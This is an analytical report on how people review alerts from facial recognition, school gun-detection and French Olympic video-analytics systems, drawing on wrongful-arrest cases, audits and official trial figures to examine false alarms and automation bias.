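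No witness at the banks had identified Lipps, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. She also had a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage lacked. Her lawyers say Heck presented the match as a positive identification when he applied for the warrant.

The city and Heck deny that. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they say investigators used facial recognition alongside other methods, and they claim several kinds of legal immunity. They also acknowledge that Fargo police had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training on it. The court has not yet decided the case.

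US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without anyone interviewing her. For part of that time she was also held for probation violations in an unrelated matter, so the face match doesn't fully explain her detention. After her transfer to North Dakota, her lawyer produced bank records supporting her account that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. The detective, prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges. She left jail on 24 December, by which time she had lost her home and car.

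Fargo police had time to ask for the woman's bank records before arresting her, unlike officers answering a live alert. They did not, so she had to find the records while in jail. Fargo has since introduced more oversight and stopped using leads from West Fargo's system, which is an odd response if West Fargo's officers were the ones who handled the match properly.

### Jacksonville: the right face and the wrong man

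In a Florida case that became public in 2026, the software appears to have identified the face correctly. A man on the dating app Skout sent two photographs to an undercover officer, believing the officer was a 13-year-old girl. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the face in the Pinellas database, which holds about 15 million police photographs and 25 million driving-licence photographs. Officers then arrested a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager.

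The photographs showed the arrested man, but a sex offender had copied them from the man's Facebook page and sent them as pictures of himself. An analyst who compared the faces carefully would have approved the match, and a witness who had seen only the photographs would have picked the man from a line-up. The detective needed evidence of who controlled the account that sent them, perhaps from the phone or internet connection used to access it. According to Biometric Update, which summarises reporting by the Florida Trib, officers relied on the match alone.

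The court didn't catch the mistake right away either. After the man posted bail, it ordered him to live apart from his children, including a baby.

The same sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson, from Charlotte, North Carolina, in June 2026 over a stolen car. A fake Georgia identity card was used in the sale of the car, and a deputy used facial recognition to compare the card with a suspect in surveillance footage. News reports said the system had identified Richardson with 85% accuracy. A detective or judge who mistakes such a score for an 85% chance of guilt will see little need for further evidence. Richardson says nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida. He lost his job and custody of his children.

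Better face comparison can't prevent mistakes when an offender uses someone else's picture. It might even make those mistakes more dangerous, because officers will trust a match more when every reviewer agrees with it.

### Unreviewed searches in New York

The NYPD has more formal checks than Fargo had. A second analyst and a supervisor are supposed to approve a candidate match before it reaches investigators. On 17 November 2026, the city's Department of Investigation published an audit of how police carry out these searches, conducted by its Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD.

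About 33% of the searches that the NYPD's Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 carried a note that no supervisor had reviewed them, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. A separate unit, the Facial Identification Section, ran the roughly 26,000 analyses mentioned in the title, all in 2025. Some accounts merged the two figures, including CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a blog post from a seller of face comparison software. It attributed all 26,000 searches to the Intelligence Division and said about a third had gone ahead without a supervisor's review. The audit's figures don't support the claim that more than 8,000 searches went unchecked in 2025.

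The 33% figure should be interpreted cautiously. The inspector general found the department's written requirements ambiguous, and supervisors have no match to approve when a search produces no candidate. The peer reviews are even harder to assess because units failed to document them.

The audit also covered 98 approved requests to search for faces outside the department's own collections between October 2023 and October 2025. All came from the Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau and went to US Customs and Border Protection. The records contained no refusals and little explanation for the approvals. Every request may have been sound, but these records provide no evidence that the person approving them was exercising judgement.

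After one police unit rejects the possible matches, another may still produce one. Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, complained that the Intelligence Division's Special Activities Unit was producing matches after the Facial Identification Section had found none. If so, the first unit's decision did not protect the people who resembled the suspect. Searching each additional collection gives the software another chance to find a lookalike, and a detective who hears only about the last search may not know that earlier ones failed. The auditors also warned that separate record systems risked duplicate searches and conflicting results.

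Some New York detectives have done more than crop or enhance a picture before a search. AI Incident Database's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) describes a 2017 case in which a blurred image of a man reportedly stealing beer from a New York shop produced no useful matches. A detective then searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson. Such a search returns people who resemble the actor, so any resemblance to the man in the original image is indirect.

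The 2026 audit found that the department's software still had editing tools its policy did not allow, including a paintbrush. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively but said current staff did not. A city law passed in 2025 requires police to record changes and keep both the original and the altered picture, so a later reviewer can at least see what the analyst did. The department has also moved the Intelligence Division's searches to one centre and its requests into a central case system.

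The inspector general concluded that the NYPD largely complies with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology, but compliance doesn't show that analysts, detectives and prosecutors catch wrong matches. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the case of Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 after using facial recognition to investigate a public lewdness incident. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he said the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. Police held him for two days. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, says prosecutors continued the case even after she told them she had evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was later dismissed.

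### Why the counts differ

Several organisations have counted wrongful arrests that followed a face match. Their totals rise over time, but they don't measure quite the same thing.

| Published | Who gave the figure | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Washington Post | 8 | Known wrongful arrests |
| March 2026 | Federation of American Scientists | at least 9 | Documented arrests tied to misidentification |
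| June 2026 | CBS News | over a dozen | Wrongful arrests "linked to" the technology |
| September 2026 | Clare Garvie, Policing Project | at least 16 | Known wrongful arrests because of a match |
| December 2026 | Legal Aid Society | 7 in five years | Cases it has seen itself |

Part of the rise comes from cases that reached the public long after the arrest. A man named Dillon, helped by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), did not sue over his arrest in Jacksonville Beach until June 2026. He had told police that he was more than 300 miles away at the time of the crime. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* calls him Richard and dates the arrest to 2023, while Biometric Update calls him Robert and gives August 2024. These are the same man, so a list of cases merged from different sources could count him twice.

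Which cases count also depends on the definition. The Jacksonville supermarket manager was wrongfully arrested because of a face match, but he was arguably not misidentified, because the face in the photographs was his.

In other cases, the software's role is disputed. Police in Minnesota detained Kylese Perryman for five days in 2021 over a carjacking and robberies. His lawyers blamed facial recognition. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports that the county at one point said its analysts had tried the technology but the images weren't clear enough. A detective had compared photographs himself and identified Perryman. Perryman was innocent either way, but his case belongs on the list only if the software helped lead police to him.

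All the totals are probably too low. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of AI systems, some defendants never learned that facial recognition had contributed to their arrest. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording that they used AI. The known cases also over-represent people who could prove where they were. Someone who was at home alone on the night of a robbery may never clear their name, and so may never appear in a count. An undercount is plausible because the Legal Aid Society, a single organisation in New York, has seen seven cases, almost as many as the Federation documented for the whole country.

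None of these numbers can be used to calculate an error rate. The Federation of American Scientists says the NYPD made 2,878 arrests with the help of facial recognition in the first five years it used the technology. Dividing the Legal Aid Society's seven cases by that total gives 0.24%, but the two figures cover different periods, and the seven are only the cases that reached one group of lawyers. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of arrests that began with a match and investigate each one for evidence of innocence. Checking for convictions wouldn't be enough, because innocent people sometimes plead guilty.

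The documented cases show that the harm can be severe. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail over an assault after police ran a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. Porcha Woodruff was held for 11 hours over a carjacking while eight months pregnant, although the woman in the footage wasn't pregnant. Most of the people in the documented cases are black, but Lipps is white.

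### Detroit's stricter rule

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed to a stricter rule than the usual warning that a match is only a lead. Its police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They also may not hold a line-up based on a match unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The city agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

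The ban on line-ups deals with the double counting that led to Williams's arrest. Under the usual rule, the detective could say that he had treated the match as a lead and then corroborated it with a witness. Under the new rule, he would first have had to find other evidence connecting Williams to the theft.

The rule would also have helped in Fargo and Jacksonville if officers there had followed it. It requires evidence of what the suspect did, so it works even when the software has found the right face. But a detective who already believes the match may decide that a similar build or an old conviction counts as "independent" evidence, and then the prosecutor and judge must be willing to disagree. Fargo's defence, that its investigators also used other methods, shows how easily police can claim to have met a looser standard.

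It is unknown whether the rule has prevented wrongful arrests. Detroit had three publicly known cases in the five years before the settlement, including those of Williams and Woodruff. At that rate, if Detroit had changed nothing, it would have about a 22% chance of no new case in the following two and a half years, so having no new cases would be weak evidence that the rule works. Detroit could learn more by counting the matches that detectives dropped because they found no other evidence against the person, and checking how many people in a sample of those matches were innocent.

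## Gun detection in American schools: analysts with seconds to decide

American detectives who receive a face match have days or weeks to look for other evidence, but the person who checks a gun alert from a school camera has seconds, because if the gun is real, someone may be about to fire it. ZeroEyes and Omnilert sell gun-detection software to schools, and both offer to have a person look at the image before anyone calls the police. In late 2025, this human check failed in different ways at two schools, and armed officers went to one in Florida over a clarinet and one in Maryland over a bag of crisps.

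### Who looks at the picture

Both systems use a school's existing cameras. ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, according to TechSpot. When the software finds a possible gun, it sends the detection to the company's own monitoring centre, where an analyst decides whether to alert the school and the police. The analyst receives footage according to TechSpot, but images according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, says the company hires analysts with military or police experience who stay calm and know guns well.

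Omnilert lets customers choose whether alerts go to its own monitoring centres or to their security staff, according to its announcement of a contract with schools in Charles County, Maryland. Omnilert said a later version of the system sends still images and a short video clip. It also said its monitors could verify a gun "in as little as three seconds", and that the system could call police and lock doors two seconds later.

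The company gives three seconds as the time for its fastest checks, not the average. That may be enough to recognise a pistol in a sharp picture. When the picture is blurred, the reviewer has little to go on except the software's suggestion, so automation bias is most likely to matter then. In the face matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people also relied on the system most when they had only two seconds to look.

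Baltimore County, Maryland, uses both kinds of reviewer. Omnilert's monitors look first and forward what they can't dismiss to the school district, whose safety staff then validate or cancel the alert. The district budgets $560,000 a year for the monitoring, about $5 per student, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

### The clarinet

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes sent police an alert from Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The alert described a man in camouflage pointing a "suspected weapon" down a hallway, holding it like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that an officer searched classrooms but found nobody and heard no disturbance. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review, the weapon might be a band instrument. He went to the band room, where students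 were hiding, and found a boy in a military costume with a clarinet.

The boy had dressed as a character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day. He said he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet, and police took no further action.

The costume, which included a tactical vest, probably made the mistake more likely. A long dark object looks more like a rifle when the person holding it looks like a soldier. School staff knew it was a dress-up day, but an analyst at the company's centre probably did not.

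It isn't clear whether more time alone would have let the analyst recognize the clarinet. According to the Post, someone looked again at the image that ZeroEyes had flagged. If so, a slightly longer look could have been enough. News 6, citing the same police report, says the correction came from a review of the school's security cameras, which may have shown the boy from another angle or a moment later. In that case, the analyst may have needed more footage as well as more time.

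"We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," Alaimo of ZeroEyes told The Washington Post. He said it was better to send police than not to, and that school and police officials want the company to forward an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

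One parent, Kylee Ciullo, thought the jokes about the clarinet were unfair to the company. She said the school's letter had left out the camouflage, so people didn't know how alarming the picture was. A professional had thought it serious enough for a lockdown.

Alaimo's defence is reasonable up to a point. The object wasn't a gun, so the alert was false, but forwarding a false alert can still be the right decision if the danger seemed likely enough at the time. But this defence could cover nearly any false alert. A company that doesn't count such cases as errors will report very few errors, even if police often search schools and find no gun.

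### When to forward a doubtful alert

Whether to forward an alert depends on how likely a real gun is and on how much worse it would be to miss one than to raise a false alarm. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the gun is real. Count the cost of a false alarm as 1 and the cost of missing a gun as k. Forwarding the alert then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and dropping it has an expected cost of p × k. Forwarding is the better choice when

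```
p × k > 1 − p,   that is, when   p > 1 / (1 + k)
```

If missing a gun is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should forward any alert with more than a 10% chance of being a gun. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%, and if it is 999 times as bad, 0.1%. For alerts right at these cut-offs, the reviewer accepts 9, 99 and 999 false alarms, respectively, for every real gun.

Suppose the software flags 10,000 objects in a year. The reviewer correctly dismisses 9,600 as harmless and recognises four as guns. The other 396 are too blurred to identify, and one of them is a gun, so each has about a 0.25% chance of being real. If k is 99, the reviewer should dismiss all 396, because 395 false alarms would do more harm than one missed gun. If k is 999, the reviewer should forward them all, and 395 of the 400 forwarded alerts, or about 99%, will be false even though the reviewer hasn't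 misjudged any pictures.

So a high share of false alerts doesn't show that reviewers are careless or trust the machine too much. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has studied school security systems, says that people who are told a computer has seen a gun and that seconds matter will err on the side of calling it a weapon. When k is high, the arithmetic leads to the same decision even for a reviewer who has no faith in the computer. In signal detection terms, a high k lowers the reviewer's criterion for calling an object a gun but doesn't improve their ability to recognise one.

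A preference for forwarding on "a fraction of a doubt" implies a k in the hundreds or thousands, which may be defensible when children could die. But the harm of missing a gun should include only what an alert would have prevented. Many guns in schools are never fired, and some alerts would come too late. Suppose forwarding an alert about a real gun saves a life once in 100 times, and sending armed police to a false alarm kills someone once in 100,000 times. Counting deaths alone, missing a gun is then 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, so k is 1,000. Both chances are invented, but any estimate of k should include the risk of deaths from false alarms. Counting the fear of children hiding in classrooms would lower k further.

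False alarms may also do more harm as they accumulate, because staff who have seen many could respond more slowly to a real alert. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns of this "alarm fatigue", and of the danger when armed police come to a school looking for a gunman.

An analyst should also need stronger evidence to send an alert that brings police and a lockdown than one that only prompts another person to look. If a second person reviews the alert, a false one may take up a minute of their time, so the first reviewer can reasonably forward almost anything. Baltimore County nominally had this arrangement.

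### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged what he was holding, and one of the company's monitors looked at an image and forwarded the alert. According to a lawsuit that Allen and three other students filed in November 2026, the software had estimated a 90% probability of a gun.

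The district's safety staff cancelled the alert before anyone called the police. The times below come from the *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update*, which Baltimore County Public Schools issued with the county police.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert to the district |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The head of school safety, a safety manager and a police representative review and cancel it |
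| 7:17 pm | The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation had no effect. The Baltimore Banner reports that the alert had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal told them she noticed the message only after police had said the school grounds were clear.

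Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says instead that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The difference matters for the lawsuit because overriding the cancellation would have been a choice. The investigators' account, which rests partly on her own word, supports the view that she missed the message by accident. The complaint says she didn't acknowledge the cancellation notice, which fits either version.

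The cancellation notified people of the safety staff's decision but didn't stop anyone from acting on the original alert. The district says other staff received alerts for awareness only, and that an administrator with concerns should have contacted the central safety office. The principal tried to reach safety staff but also went to the school's police officer, who had to call the precinct because it was after school hours. The watchdog also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

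Sending alerts to more people can make this kind of mistake more likely. If two reviewers must both approve an alert, a false one goes through only when both are wrong, but if any one of 15 people can call the police, one mistake is enough. If each of the 15 had a 1% chance of taking a harmless picture for a gun and acting on it, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 14%. At Kenwood, three people judged the picture correctly, but a fourth person's mistake overrode their judgment.

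The complaint says at least six police cars came and officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched four students. It also says the officers had the picture but didn't look at it first. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports a further claim that one officer told the students "AI is not the best". No court has ruled on these allegations. County police defended their response, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Allen, who saw the picture afterwards, said it looked like a bag of crisps. His grandfather said Allen was in therapy by November.

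As in Florida, officials said the technology had worked. The superintendent said it "did what it was supposed to do" by sending an alert for people to verify, Government Technology reports. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. In 2026 the company apologised for what the students went through. It said its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome". It also said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

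The investigators found that the design of Omnilert's notifications made cancellations easy to miss. They recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and replace text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. These changes should help, but they still rely on people noticing a cancellation. A stricter design would replace the picture with the cancellation notice, or alert principals only after safety staff had validated the alert. If validation had been required, Kenwood's principal would never have received the alert, because safety staff cancelled it. But waiting would also delay the warning of a real gun, by up to two minutes if the review took as long as it did at Kenwood. A district might therefore prefer to let principals lock the doors at once but have the safety office decide whether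 to call the police.

Allen is black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. But software can make more mistakes about some groups without being told who belongs to them, so comparing false alert rates between groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software can't show.

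Within weeks, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Students had to move while officers searched the building. The officers found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

### Few independent figures

The most useful independent figures come from the Inspector General's investigation. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. Together, these rates imply that fewer than 1 in 2,500 flagged objects led to a call that the Inspector General considered necessary.

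In their lawsuit, the students cite the investigation to support their claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false. Matthews points out that the findings don't quite support this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even so, very few can have been emergencies. The score at Kenwood can't have meant a 90% chance of a gun unless alerts with a 90% score were far more reliable than the rest.

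If Omnilert's monitors estimate the chances accurately, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the alerts they forward is a real threat, they must be forwarding some alerts that they think have less than a 1% chance of being real. They are therefore treating a missed gun as more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That is sensible if a false alarm only means a quick check by district staff, but much harder to justify if it can end with police pointing guns at teenagers.

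Engel says the county gets 12 false positives a day. If he means forwarded alerts, that is nearly 8,800 in two years, consistent with the "thousands" the watchdog reported. The monitors would then see about 300 flagged objects a day from this one district and reject about 288. Across the 9,500 cameras the watchdog counted, 8,800 alerts is less than one per camera in two years. As with faces in a crowd, software that is rarely wrong about any one scene can still be wrong in nearly every alert.

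These reviewers stop a far larger share of false alerts than the officers at live facial recognition deployments in London and Western Australia. Their task is often easier, since many flagged objects probably look nothing like a gun to a person. But the watchdog's published figures don't show how many real guns the reviewers rejected, and a reviewer who dismisses a pistol as a phone may never learn of the mistake unless someone fires the gun.

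No comparable independent count exists for ZeroEyes. The company says it detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but that figure comes without counts of false alerts or missed guns. TechSpot reports that ZeroEyes has released little data on its accuracy. The Florida district, which pays $250,000 for the subscription, would not say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat. Before the clarinet incident, a false alert from ZeroEyes about a rifle had sent a school in Clute, Texas, into lockdown in 2023.

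Supporters can point to a district where an AI system identified six real firearms, an example cited in the security trade press article *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026). This shows that such systems can find guns, but not how many they miss or how many false alarms a school must accept for each gun found.

Reviewers also can't correct the detector when it raises no alert. In January 2025, a 17-year-old killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert's software. The gun was too far from the cameras for the system to detect it, the Post reports, citing CNN. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company hadn't properly disclosed such limits.

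A district could run its own test for missed guns. Staff could carry replicas past the cameras when the school is empty, at different distances and in different light, and count how many the software flags and how many the analysts forward. The district would have to warn the police and anyone else who receives alerts, but not the analysts. A demonstration run by the seller, like the live one ZeroEyes gave at a high school in Oviedo in 2021, can't replace this kind of test.

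## Behaviour and crowd alerts in France: control-room operators and shop staff

A correct gun alert in a school nearly always calls for action. Software that monitors crowds and railway stations also raises many alerts that are correct but unimportant, such as one about a bucket a cleaner has left on a platform. French police and transport companies tested this kind of software around the 2024 Paris Olympics, and an official committee published counts of the alerts and how operators responded to them.

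### What the Olympics law allowed

French towns had bought such software before 2023, but its legality was doubtful. CNIL's *Caméras dites «intelligentes» ou «augmentées» dans les espaces publics* (2022) set out the French data protection authority's view that only a specific law could allow police to use it in public places. Parliament then passed one, the Olympics law of 19 May 2023. Until 31 March 2025, police, fire services and transport security staff could use software to analyse camera footage in real time. They could do so only to protect people at sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, and on the transport serving those events. A decree listed eight things that the software could report:

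- an abandoned object;
- a weapon;
- a person or vehicle moving against the flow;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a crowd movement, such as a sudden rush;
- a crowd that is too dense;
- a fire breaking out.

The law banned facial recognition and other biometric identification. The software could only alert an operator to an event, and no decision about an individual could rest on an alert alone. The Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution, cited this human control as one reason for finding that the law respected privacy.

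The Paris police, the national railway company SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the town of Cannes took part. Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025) covers their tests at 33 events between April and December 2024, on up to about 800 cameras. The committee included members of parliament and independent experts, but also representatives of the users. It relied on figures that each user had compiled by its own criteria.

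An alert gave the operator the camera, time and type of event, but nothing on the image marked the person or object that had triggered it. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred staff to judge the scene without the software's influence. The face-matching experiments by Fysh and Bindemann and by Howard and colleagues support SNCF's caution, since a "same person" label swayed people's judgements of the same two photographs. Without a marker, operators have to find the cause of an alert themselves and can't simply agree with a box drawn around a bag. But SNCF's operators said the cause was not always easy to find, and an operator who sees nothing wrong can't tell whether the software made a mistake or they missed something.

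SNCF's operators could look for the cause on any of the company's 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region. RATP set up two stages of human review. Operators in a separate room judged every alert, in pairs if they were unsure, and passed on only those that seemed to matter. The security control room then decided whether to send anyone.

### Wrong, right but unimportant, or useful

The Comité d’évaluation distinguishes two kinds of false alert. The first is a technical error, such as reporting a puddle as an abandoned bag. In the second, the software correctly detects what its operator set it to detect, but the alert is of no use, as when a person on the railway tracks turns out to be a maintenance worker. The table separates both kinds from the alerts that users considered relevant. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

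| Event | User and period | Alerts | Wrong | Right | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 1,222 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) | 42 | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 (62%) | 102 | 21 |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) | 305 | 1 |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) | 359 | Not given |
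| Against the flow | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 21 | Not given |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) | 4 | Not given |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 2 | Not given |

RATP's operators received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics. About 25% were wrong and 75% were correct but unimportant. The operators passed the remaining 14 (0.7%) to the security control room. The Paris police reported only the total number of relevant alerts, 55 out of 431. They kept no statistics during the Olympics because officers were not yet used to the software.

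The software was most useful for detecting people in forbidden areas. Most of its mistakes came from perspective, since a person on a platform can appear to be on the track in a flat image. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue, moving branches, animals and insects also set it off. SNCF counted 893 forbidden-area alerts over six events, of which 660 were correct. The company also reported that more than 80% of all its alerts during the Olympics were correct, but by its other figures the share was at most 78%.

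Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. Of SNCF's 168 wrong alerts, 94 were about station furniture and 35 about things such as reflections and puddles. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were about cleaning and maintenance equipment. The other 21 were about objects worth checking, but none led SNCF to send anyone out. The software also reported people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. Both transport companies still want this function. SNCF sets up a security cordon for about 14,000 abandoned objects a year, so finding a bag's owner a few minutes sooner could spare many passengers a delay.

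Crowd alerts were usually correct, but this was partly because users had set the thresholds high to limit the number of alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. It had received only one before, at a Taylor Swift concert. When density alerts were correct, staff were usually already there.

Fall and fire detection gave the worst results. The Paris police stopped using fall detection after early tests because the software confused people with any object of similar size. In Cannes, it reported a kerb as a person on the ground. Vehicle lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise set off false fire alerts.

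Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival in May 2024, the software reported outstretched arms and people scratching their noses as guns, but missed some guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. With better camera positions and settings, it later detected soldiers' rifles and toy guns. At the Christmas market, municipal police went to the fairground after a weapon alert and found a blunt katana that someone had won as a prize. No other alert in Cannes led to an on-the-spot check.

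### What staff did with the alerts

The committee called the number of interventions due to the software extremely low. It credited the Paris police with one, for an intruder at Vaires-sur-Marne. The police figure of 55 relevant alerts is higher because it includes any alert that led the control room to act, while the committee was looking for risks that nobody would otherwise have noticed. SNCF intervened seven times, six for people in forbidden areas and one for an abandoned object.

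RATP claims 62 operational interventions based directly on alerts. According to the committee, 62 is the number of alerts that operators passed to the security control room for a further check, and only a few of those led to an intervention.

The Olympics were a poor test of the software's usefulness. Police, soldiers and volunteers filled the venues and stations, so someone on the spot usually noticed a problem first. At one stadium, a camera was pointed at a side entrance that police were already guarding. The software helped more at Vaires-sur-Marne, where police had a large, empty riverbank to cover. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, notes that both parliamentarians and the committee found that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games.

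A count of interventions also leaves out some benefits. RATP learned where people often walked onto the tracks and changed its security arrangements there. It also halved the time between an alert and its response. A single intervention can also matter a great deal. After an alert at the Gare du Nord in Paris, an operator found a person on the Eurostar tracks who, according to SNCF, had gone under a locomotive. Police arrested the person further along.

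The alerts had few recorded consequences for the people filmed. RATP issued no official offence reports after an alert, and municipal police in Cannes made no arrests. SNCF issued one report, to someone who had entered a closed tunnel. The report named the operator who saw the offence on camera but did not mention the software. That fits the law, because a person did observe the offence. But in a less clear case, this omission would make it harder for the recipient to challenge the alert.

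### How useless alerts affect attention

RATP's operators dismissed more than 99% of the alerts they received during the Olympics. Before the Games, CNCDH (2024), the human rights commission that Dumortier advises, had warned that automation bias would make operators carry out the machine's suggestions more than check them, but operators in these tests did the opposite.

That is a far higher rejection rate than police reviewers of live facial recognition have shown, and most of the dismissals were probably correct. But when nearly every alert is dismissed, operators may miss the few that are relevant. An RATP operator who dismissed them all would have agreed with colleagues' judgements 99.3% of the time, yet missed all 14 relevant alerts. The risk was different in Western Australia, where an officer could have approved every face alert and been right 97% of the time.

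People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also find targets harder to detect when they are rare, as with impostors in passport checks, and alarm fatigue can add to the problem. The French tests did not measure how many important alerts operators dismissed, so they can't show how strong these effects were.

The alerts can create a lot of work. During the 13 days of the Cannes festival, software from the company Videtics raised 37,194 alerts from 17 cameras. That is about one every 30 seconds, day and night, for a single officer on duty who also had to keep a log by hand. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alerts, and none required anyone to go to the scene. They never got to the other 31%, so an alert about a real emergency would have had roughly a three in ten chance of being missed if it stood out no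 more than the rest. Staff told the Comité d’évaluation that the system was unsustainable and discouraging.

SNCF's operators were much happier, although most of their abandoned-object alerts were wrong too. They received 1,552 alerts in 56 days, about 28 a day, and handled them alongside their usual work. One said the false alerts didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. In an internal survey, five out of six operators wanted the tests to continue. So the number of alerts per hour may matter more to operators than the share that are useless.

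If each alert takes half a minute to check, RATP's operators spent about 17 hours checking alerts during the Olympics, or 75 minutes for each alert they passed on. At the same rate, officers in Cannes spent more than 210 hours checking alerts and found nothing.

Cannes later raised its alert thresholds, chose its cameras more carefully and let officers do other work while they waited for alerts. Staff then became more positive about the system. But a higher threshold can also make the software miss real events, and users rarely checked for these. Dangerous crowding or other disruption on 30 July 2024 led SNCF to review its density detection at the Gare de Lyon. None of the cameras set up for that purpose had a view that could have detected overcrowding.

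The committee had wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or walking into a forbidden area, to see whether the software detected them. If the operators didn't know about the exercise, it would also show whether they dismissed the resulting alerts. SNCF operators asked for a way to switch off a camera that keeps raising false alerts. That would reduce distractions, but someone would have to make sure the camera was switched back on.

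### Shoplifting gestures

Shops use similar software to look for theft. In its response to a CNIL consultation, Veesion (2022), a French company, described its product as a decision-support tool and put the cost of shoplifting in France at €5 billion a year. ACN (2023), an industry group, wrote in its own response that such software shows security guards where and when to look at their screens. It said the aim was to make guards more effective, not to replace them.

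The committee's distinction between technical and operational errors matters even more here. Suppose the software reports 100 customers for moving a hand from a shelf to a pocket, and all 100 did so. If 90 of them were putting away a phone or a shopping list, the software vendor could say that every detection was correct, even though 90% of the shop's alerts were about innocent people. An accuracy figure for gesture detection therefore means little unless the vendor states whether an alert counts as correct when it identifies the gesture or only when it identifies a theft.

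An unimportant alert also has different consequences in a shop. A metro operator who sees a maintenance worker on the track dismisses the alert, and the worker never knows about it. A shop employee often can't tell from the footage what a customer put in their pocket. The employee can check the shelf or watch the customer for longer, but in a small shop they may have no colleague to ask. If they are still unsure, they must either let a possible thief leave or confront someone who may have done nothing wrong.

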